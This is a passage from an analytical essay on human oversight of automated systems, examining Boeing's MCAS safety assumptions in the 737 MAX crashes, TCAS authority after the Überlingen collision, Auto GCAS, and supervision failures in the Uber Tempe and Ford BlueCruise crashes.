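A different crew took off the next morning as flight 610. The stick shaker started again, and the left and right instruments disagreed on speed and altitude. The first officer asked air traffic control for the altitude on its radar display. The display showed the altitude that the aircraft was transmitting, so it could not serve as an independent check. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which the first officer had trouble finding.

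MCAS first activated about two minutes into the flight, when the flaps were fully retracted, and ran for ten seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up and had the flaps extended, which kept MCAS off. About two minutes later, the crew retracted the flaps again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain corrected it each time while the first officer read through the airspeed checklist.

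The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer pulled hard on the column but trimmed only briefly, answering one eight-second activation with one second of nose-up trim. The force on his column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handover, and all 189 people on board died.

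On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. It described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the second crash using the preliminary findings of both investigations. Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right one. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain corrected part of this movement. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS acted again. He fully corrected the second movement but not what remained of the first.

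The crew then discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them, as the directive required. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, so someone had probably switched it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the aircraft pitched down. All 157 people on board died.

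### How the assumption justified a single sensor

When manufacturers assess the safety of an aircraft system, they classify each possible failure by its consequences, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure has to be. KNKT gives the limits as one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure and one in ten million flight hours for a hazardous one.

Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column getting heavier, and could then hold the aircraft level with the column and trim away the force. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure, which they were supposed to know by heart. According to KNKT, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within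 three seconds.

The rest of the design followed from this. For a failure classed as major, Boeing didn't have to draw up a fault tree, trace the effects of each component's failure, or add a second sensor. In terms of the formula for supervised systems, Boeing set the pilots' catch rate at 1 before it decided how reliable the machine had to be.

KNKT estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the first crash. With two sensors per aircraft, that is one failure in a million sensor hours, which is rare enough for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. But a single failure is a weak basis for estimating a rate. Across the whole 737 family, Boeing recorded 25 stick shaker activations during or shortly after take-off, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in ten million hours, close to the limit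 for a hazardous failure. The sensor may therefore have been reasonably reliable, but when it failed, the aircraft depended entirely on its pilots.

The customary limit for failures that can destroy an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. If a sensor fails once in a million hours, crews must lose the aircraft in no more than about one of every 1,000 such failures to meet that limit. Two of the three crews described here lost their aircraft. Three flights are far too few to give a failure rate, but they make one in 1,000 very hard to believe.

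Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have, and the test pilots felt the force on the column and saw the trim wheel turn. But Boeing didn't simulate a false sensor reading, so the stick shaker did not activate and the speed and altitude alerts did not appear. Boeing told the NTSB that the test was about the response to MCAS, whatever had triggered it.

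This omission matters because the false reading that set off MCAS also produced the noise and contradictory instrument readings that made MCAS hard for the pilots to recognise. They were therefore most likely to miss the error in the situation where it occurred. A catch rate measured in a quiet cockpit is weak evidence of how often pilots would catch the error under those conditions.

The three-second figure was also a poor guide. Under the FAA guidance that KNKT cites, a pilot testing an autopilot failure waits at least three seconds after recognising the failure before starting to recover. This wait makes the test harder, but it isn't evidence that ordinary crews recover that fast. Boeing's assumption was about right for pilots' first response, pulling on the column, but wrong for the trimming they had to do next. The captain of flight 610 pulled on the column within two seconds of the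 first activation, but he did not trim until it had ended, ten seconds after it began.

### How far MCAS could go, and what pilots knew

At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, out of a possible 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement. After flight tests showed that it needed to move the stabiliser further at low speed, Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations were then enough to reach the full 4.2 degrees, which would have taken seven under the old limit.

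The change also affected how much time a pilot had to respond. At the trim speed KNKT reports, the stabiliser takes a little over two seconds to move 0.6 degrees and about nine seconds to move 2.5 degrees. If a pilot took three seconds to begin responding, MCAS would already have stopped under the old limit, with the stabiliser only slightly out of place. Under the new limit, it kept moving the stabiliser for another six seconds unless the pilot used the trim switches.

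The investigators disagree about whether Boeing tested the larger stabiliser movement. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the revised MCAS in a motion simulator and left its hazard class unchanged. KNKT says that Boeing simulated unintended activation only up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected the pilot to trim fully after each. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the new limit but did not update the main safety document for the stabiliser. The FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore not have known about the new limit.

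Pilots had the authority to interrupt MCAS with the trim switches and to disable it with the cutout switches. But MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot released the trim switches, and if the pilot had reversed only part of its movement, each cycle left the stabilizer further nose-down. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS, because Boeing had disabled that interruption so that MCAS could work.

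The pilots' manuals and training didn't mention MCAS. Starting in March 2016, the month it decided to revise MCAS, Boeing proposed leaving the system out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences from the previous model, and the FAA agreed. Gaube and colleagues require an overseer to have both understanding and control. The crew of flight 610 had some control over MCAS, but they couldn't understand it because they didn't know it existed.

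An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might also have helped them. The MAX was supposed to display one, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. KNKT thinks the previous crew would most likely have reported such an alert, which would have pointed the engineers to the sensor.

### Boeing's reasons and the critics' answer

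Boeing's case was stronger than it may look after two crashes. Its assumptions about pilots were standard in the industry and consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and it used them for all its models. The runaway-stabiliser procedure works whatever the cause of the movement, so pilots did not need to diagnose a sensor fault to use it. Boeing left MCAS out of the manual because it ran in the background without input from the crew, and because a procedure for responding to a malfunction already existed. It could also cite a federal rule that keeps information out of the manual if it doesn't bear directly on airworthiness or if the crew has no control over the matter. Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that, after the crashes, Boeing still maintained that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow the procedure.

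The crew on the evening flight to Jakarta eventually solved it that way. But according to KNKT, a faulty MCAS doesn't look like a typical runaway stabiliser, which keeps moving. MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed, and didn't move the stabiliser again for five seconds. An older function on the 737 also moves the trim automatically in normal flight, so pilots could easily mistake MCAS turning the trim wheel for that function. The stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the wheel. Boeing also relied on the crew's memory of the procedure, although the training for pilots moving to the MAX did not cover it again.

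Investigators still disagree about how much the crews' performance mattered. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report on flight 302, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), names only MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB (2023) objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, said that concentrating on Boeing means missing other safety lessons. KNKT did find weaknesses in the Lion Air crew, including poor communication and a first officer whose training records already showed difficulty handling the aircraft.

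The original analysis is still flawed despite these weaknesses, because a safety assessment has to cover the pilots who will actually fly the aircraft, including those who communicate badly or are slow to find a checklist. If the design is safe only with better pilots, the assessment should have shown that.

### The redesign and the new rules

The MAX was grounded worldwide for 20 months. In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS: it will activate only if both sensors agree, it will act only once in response to a false reading, and the pilot will always be able to counteract it with the control column.

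Comparing the two sensors' readings makes unintended activation less likely. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but MCAS can stay off whenever the readings differ. The aircraft then flies without MCAS, which matters only if the crew also gets close to a stall on that flight. The comparison can still fail if both sensors give the same false reading, for example because technicians have made the same mistake on both.

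The other two changes limit the harm if MCAS activates wrongly. With a single activation, small uncorrected movements can no longer add up. The limit on its authority lets a pilot who only pulls back, as the crews did at first, keep control of the aircraft while working out what is wrong. These limits depend less on a prediction of human behaviour than the original argument did, since they require the pilot to do much less, although a pilot still has to pull back.

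The redesign of MCAS does not deal with the confusion in the cockpit, because a false reading can still set off the stick shaker and disrupt the speed and altitude displays. Much of the NTSB report is about this problem. In seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that a failure could produce, to require the same for other airliners, and to notify foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write them into its certification rules, and to set standards for systems that tell a crew which problem to deal with first and require such systems on airliners. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

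The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots. In December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems help the crew prioritise. Congress later exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, but in return required the MAX family to get an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning.

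In August 2024 the FAA revised its main rule on system safety to state explicitly that no single failure may have catastrophic consequences. But whether a failure counts as catastrophic still depends partly on how the crew is expected to respond. Boeing had classed a faulty MCAS as major rather than catastrophic, so under the same assumptions about pilots, the revised rule would not have required a second sensor.

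## Aircraft collision avoidance and the rule that the machine's order comes first

Most airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft and orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Here the machine supervises people. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and the device intervenes when they and the pilots have failed to. Its order can contradict the controller's, so pilots need to know which to obey. The international rules on this became clear only after a collision near the German town of Überlingen killed 71 people in 2002.

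### How TCAS works

The device is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the collision, explains the version on board both aircraft. TCAS transmits a radio signal, and the transponders of other aircraft reply automatically. It uses the delay before each reply to calculate the other aircraft's distance, and a directional antenna to find its direction. The reply also contains the aircraft's altitude. TCAS needs no ground equipment, so it can still work when a controller's radar or attention fails, but it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

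TCAS uses successive replies to calculate how fast the two aircraft are closing and when they will be closest. At cruising altitude, it gives a warning, called a traffic advisory, about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft would pass too close vertically, it gives a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend. At Überlingen, the order came when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at roughly 0.2 nautical miles per second, which put them about 35 seconds from their closest point.

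If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. Each pilot has to disconnect the autopilot, begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

By a rough calculation, an aircraft that responds after five seconds, and takes another three to reach the required vertical speed, climbs or descends about 700 feet in 35 seconds. If two aircraft start at the same altitude, they pass about 1,400 feet apart when both crews obey, and about 700 feet apart when one obeys and the other stays level. If the other crew instead moves in the same direction at the same speed, the aircraft gain no separation. Manoeuvring against the order is therefore much worse than ignoring it. German aviation guidance warned pilots of this before the accident, explaining that TCAS might be coordinating with another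 aircraft without their knowledge.

### The collision at Überlingen

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, many of them schoolchildren. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed almost at a right angle.

A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague was resting, which the company had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Technicians were working on the equipment, so he had no visual conflict alert and no main telephone system. He was also handling a late arrival at another airport on a second screen, and he didn't notice that the two aircraft were converging.

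Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an automatic alert about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They had no authority to instruct the pilots. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency radio frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach.

The table follows the BFU's reconstruction of the last 50 seconds. An instructor in the right-hand seat commanded the Tupolev, while the pilot in the left-hand seat flew it.

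| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic, which the crew has already seen on the display | TCAS warns of traffic while the copilot is away from his seat |
| 43 | The controller starts to instruct the crew to descend quickly. The instructor calls for a descent before the message ends | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain begins one within about two seconds |
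| 33 | The copilot mentions the order to climb. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 30 | The pilot pulls back on the control column, and the descent stops getting faster | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it | |
| 27 | The pilot pushes the column forward again | The copilot remarks on the traffic |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent, and the captain complies |
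| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot points this out | |
| 2 | | The captain pushes the column fully forward |
| 1 | The pilot pulls the column back abruptly | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller's instruction to descend reached the Tupolev crew seven seconds before the contradictory TCAS order, and they had already started down when the TCAS order came. The instruction made sense to them because they had been watching the other aircraft and expected to have to avoid it. The BFU thinks that apparently only the copilot, who was sitting behind the pilot and had no official duties on that flight, recognised the importance of the TCAS order.

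The controller did not know that he was contradicting TCAS, because the system did not transmit its orders to the ground. He could learn of them only from a crew, and the Boeing crew could not report its descent earlier because the radio channel was busy. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left, and the instructor looked for it on the wrong side.

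TCAS could in principle have reversed its orders once it was clear that the Tupolev was descending. But the software required, among other things, that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This condition prevented frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Because both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, they did not meet the conditions. When the Boeing captain obeyed the order to descend faster, he even reduced the vertical distance between them. He did what the system required, but it was designed on the assumption that the other crew would also obey. Engineers later changed the software so that it could reverse its orders when both aircraft were climbing or descending together.

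### Which order should come first

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had left it unclear whether a TCAS order came first. In a volume of mainly technical specifications, it warned pilots not to manoeuvre against a TCAS order. But in its procedures for flight crews, it described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" to decide how to resolve a conflict. ICAO's instruction to controllers not to interfere with a TCAS manoeuvre applied only once the pilot had reported it.

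The Tupolev's flight manual was no clearer. It described following the controller's instructions and keeping a visual lookout as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. Even the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which the BFU thought could be read as meaning that the controller came first.

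The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing captain had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator less than a week before the accident. The Tupolev crew had studied TCAS and trained with it in a parked aircraft, but their airline had no simulator equipped with it. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so the crew rarely flew with it.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew manoeuvred against the TCAS order. It listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the deeper causes. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had already nearly collided when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS had ordered it to climb.

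The BFU argued that the only permitted response to a TCAS order should be to follow it immediately. TCAS gives an order only when other means of keeping the aircraft apart have not worked well enough, and pausing to consult the controller can use up the time needed to escape. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but pointed out that a pilot has no better information for making it than TCAS does.

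Another reason to put the machine first is that the two aircraft's manoeuvres must fit together. A controller can choose a safe manoeuvre for one aircraft, but he cannot make sure it fits with the other's unless he knows what TCAS has ordered for that aircraft. Two crews may also choose the same direction, even if each uses good judgement.

In 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller instructs them to do something else. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in flight operations, a crew may refuse the order if obeying would expose the aircraft to a greater danger, such as hitting the ground or stalling.

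Under rules that already existed in 2002, once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow a TCAS order, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. He can still give the crew information about traffic. He resumes responsibility when he acknowledges the crew's report that they have returned to their assigned path, or that they are returning to it and have accepted a new instruction. Both sides can therefore tell when the machine's temporary authority has ended.

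### How often pilots obey

The rule that the machine's order comes first does not ensure that pilots follow the order correctly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of radar data for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The data came from the busiest part of European airspace and covered more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least eight seconds and compared each aircraft's vertical speed with what the order required.

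The stricter of the two methods checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The other allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the time the aircraft needs to change its vertical speed.

| Time after the order | Followed, strict method | Followed, method allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% |
| 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% |

With the more lenient method, another 31 percent of pilots were moving in the right direction after eight seconds, but too slowly. Many of the orders only required an aircraft to stop climbing or descending. Pilots correctly followed at most 33 percent of orders to start a climb or descent, like those at Überlingen, with either method.

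Reports of the study's first edition were more alarming. OPSGROUP, for example, reported that 34 percent of aircraft had manoeuvred in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski now think the strict method may count too many responses as opposite. With the lenient method, only about 5 percent of responses to climb and descend orders were in the wrong direction. Radar data also contain errors in timing and vertical speed, so recordings from the aircraft would give a more accurate figure.

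The study did not investigate why pilots failed to follow orders. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe, and others may have been slow. Lack of practice may also contribute, because orders are rare. After removing very short and faulty records, Michalski and Drozdowski counted 1,256 initial orders, or about one for every 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year receives one about every nine years.

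*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68 percent of experimental runs, but that on average they complied for 96.6 percent of the time an order lasted. Even a short lapse rules out full compliance, so a low rate of full compliance doesn't mean that pilots ignore most orders. A short lapse can still matter if it comes at the start, when pilots have little time to respond.

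TCAS also has to be switched on. Michalski and Drozdowski found that, over 14 days, it was not operating on 1.4 percent of airline flights. On another 0.6 percent, it was in a mode that gives warnings but no orders, probably in most cases because the crew had selected the wrong setting.

### Letting the autopilot fly the order

According to 50SkyShades' *risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot on its A380 and A350, partly because it was concerned that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. The aircraft then climbs or descends without any action by the pilot, who can still disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. This resembles the step from approval to veto on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because a pilot who hesitates no longer delays the manoeuvre.

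Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic response to orders increased the number of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced compliance with orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Designers therefore have to test each kind of order separately, because an overall improvement could hide a worse result in the encounters that leave the least room for error. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of TCAS orders in congested airspace, which should make pilots less likely to regard them as a nuisance.

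### A system that takes control from the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014, goes further by flying the recovery itself. It has to do so because fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground after they become disoriented, fixate on a target, or lose consciousness in a hard turn, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning.

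Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and motion to repeatedly calculate the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at that moment. It compares this path with the ground ahead, using a digital map of terrain heights, and does nothing as long as the path clears the ground by a set margin. When the path is about to fall short of that margin, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

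The designers wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would normally have done so. A pilot flying low on purpose would resent a system that pulled up early, and might switch it off. Their priorities, in order, were to do no harm, to not impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because a system that created new dangers or disrupted missions would not be worth having, even if it prevented every collision. The pilot can cancel a recovery with a switch on the control stick.

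The machine now supervises the pilot. Because pilots rarely fly into the ground, it needs an extremely low rate of wrongful interventions to do more good than harm. Waiting until the last moment to intervene lowers that rate, because most pilots who are in control have already pulled up by then.

In 2016, the Air Force released a recording of a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 dived at supersonic speed until Auto GCAS pulled it up, and he regained consciousness during the recovery. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and their crews. Calculating the system's catch rate would also require the number of crashes it should have prevented but didn't.

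### When the machine's order should prevail

Both systems have authority over a narrow task. TCAS commands only vertical movements, and Auto GCAS flies only one kind of recovery. They act when only seconds remain and a person may not have time to form an independent judgement. Their errors are also fairly easy to define. Engineers can run the software on recorded or simulated flights and count how often it intervenes when there is no danger.

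These conditions are not enough to make a machine trustworthy. MCAS also had a narrow task, but it relied on a single sensor and had too much authority. A machine with priority needs reliable inputs and limits on the damage it can do when those inputs are wrong.

Giving the machine's order priority also removes a familiar safety argument. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, explain that aviation engineers currently rely on the automation handing control to a person when a safety problem arises. If the person may be unconscious or has to obey the machine, engineers must instead show that the machine itself is safe enough.

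The main argument for giving the pilot final authority is that situations arise that the designers did not foresee. TCAS detects other aircraft with working transponders, but it does not detect an engine failure or ice on the wings. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, argue that even following a procedure takes interpretation and judgement, and describe a school of safety research that considers improvisation essential in complex systems. A software error could also affect every aircraft that uses the same version, while pilots are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

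This is a strong argument for letting pilots override the machine, but Alexander and colleagues add that anyone who relies on a person for safety must show that the person will provide it reliably. The Tupolev crew had the authority to choose, and chose with poorer information than TCAS had. Pilots are more likely to improve on the machine's decision when they have information it lacks, such as that the aircraft is about to stall. The present rule for TCAS roughly follows this distinction. A pilot may refuse an order because obeying it would be more dangerous, but not just because the controller has given a contrary instruction.

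## The Uber crash in Tempe and the task of watching a system that rarely fails

TCAS and Auto GCAS step in when a person has failed to act, but in most automated cars the machine drives and a person watches in case it makes a mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat could have braked or steered at any moment, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

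### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a mapped route. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings.

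The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. Two design choices made the system bad at predicting Herzberg's path. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed.

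| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to "other" and predicts no movement | |
| 4.2 | Changes it to vehicle, which it later predicts will continue along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | |
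| 2.6 | Changes it to bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Changes it to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Changes it to bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay before braking begins | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
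| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it detected an emergency. Each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history, and usually as a stationary one.

Uber included the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash itself. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. But the system didn't warn her when the delay began, although she was the main safeguard in an emergency. When the delay ended, the system still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only to prevent a collision, not to make one less severe.

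The delay probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact with that limit in place would still have been travelling at more than 30 mph at impact. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that kept an object's history when its classification changed. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

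### Safeguards that Uber had removed

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritise if both systems sent it commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking active and varied how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact, hardly earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. Slowing the car that late still gave Herzberg time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided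 the dummy or slowed considerably.

After the crash, Uber solved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. So with some engineering, the two systems could have checked each other.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Before the change, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Afterward, a single operator did both jobs and recorded events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB points out that the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and that a second person would also have reminded her of her duties.

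On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On her first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the section of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction.

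The safety driver could take over quickly when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she had control of the car three seconds later. In the emergency, an alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, so she had to notice the danger herself to take over in time.

The NTSB named the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against automation complacency as contributing factors.

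### Why people stop watching

Bainbridge cited the vigilance decrement, the loss of attention after about half an hour of watching. It explains only part of what happened in Tempe. The operator was 39 minutes into her trip when the car crashed, but she had been looking away since before it reached the public road.

Automation complacency fits better. In the classic experiment, published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, participants did some flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch the faults that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system detected about a third of its failures, compared with about four fifths in the other group.

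When watching the system was the participants' only task, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore came mainly from people directing their attention to other tasks. This makes some sense from their point of view, because checking a system that is nearly always right takes time from other work. The result also suggests that Uber increased the risk by giving the person watching the road a tablet to use as well. Operators can also take up other tasks on their own, as the Tempe operator did with her phone.

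The automation in the experiment missed more than one fault in ten even at its best, so the detection rates don't apply to a car that makes a dangerous mistake once in many thousands of miles. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) may be a better guide to very rare failures. In it, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

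So the catch rate can fall just because errors become rarer. But in 1,000 images, people would miss about 35 tools in the first case and only three in the second. The formula for supervised systems allows for this pattern, in which people become much less vigilant but miss far fewer tools.

*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Linda Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people generally performed better and had less work to do while it functioned, but they performed worse and understood the situation less well when it failed. These problems were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do. A self-driving car is well past that point, since it also carries out the actions it selects.

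A supervisor who looks up from a phone needs time to find the hazard, judge where it is going and choose a response. Someone who has been driving needs less time because they already know where the other road users are and how they have been moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, but the operator had only about one second.

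### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

An obvious remedy is to make drivers keep their eyes on the road. Trent Victor and colleagues, including researchers at Volvo, tested this on a track and published the study in 2018 as *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance without a mistake for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automated car did not avoid.

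The researchers had told some drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and the car reminded drivers to supervise it. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still hit the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

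Drivers on a test track may also trust the organisers not to put them in real danger, so the share could well be lower on a public road. But the experiment shows that a camera can classify a driver as fully attentive and still miss the problem, because a driver who is waiting to see whether the car will brake looks the same as one who is about to brake.

### Hands-free driving and the stopped cars

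In early 2024, two drivers on American motorways crashed into stationary cars while using BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on certain motorways without the driver's hands on the wheel, but requires the driver to watch the road. In San Antonio, the car ahead changed lanes to avoid a stationary car, which the Ford then hit at about 75 mph. In Philadelphia, the car ahead swerved around two stationary cars, and the Ford hit one of them at about 72 mph. The two crashes killed three people. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

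Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. At long range, a sign or a bridge can register as a stopped car, and unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Uber had a similar reason for its one-second delay. Both companies reduced false alarms by leaving more real emergencies to the driver.

But the drivers weren't watching the road attentively. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation display. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. A camera on the steering column was supposed to detect distraction, but it sounded an alert only after the driver had looked away for five seconds straight. At 75 mph, a car covers about 550 feet in that time. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look down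 for four seconds, glance up and look down again without setting off the alert. The camera also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the San Antonio driver received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash but took no action to avoid it.

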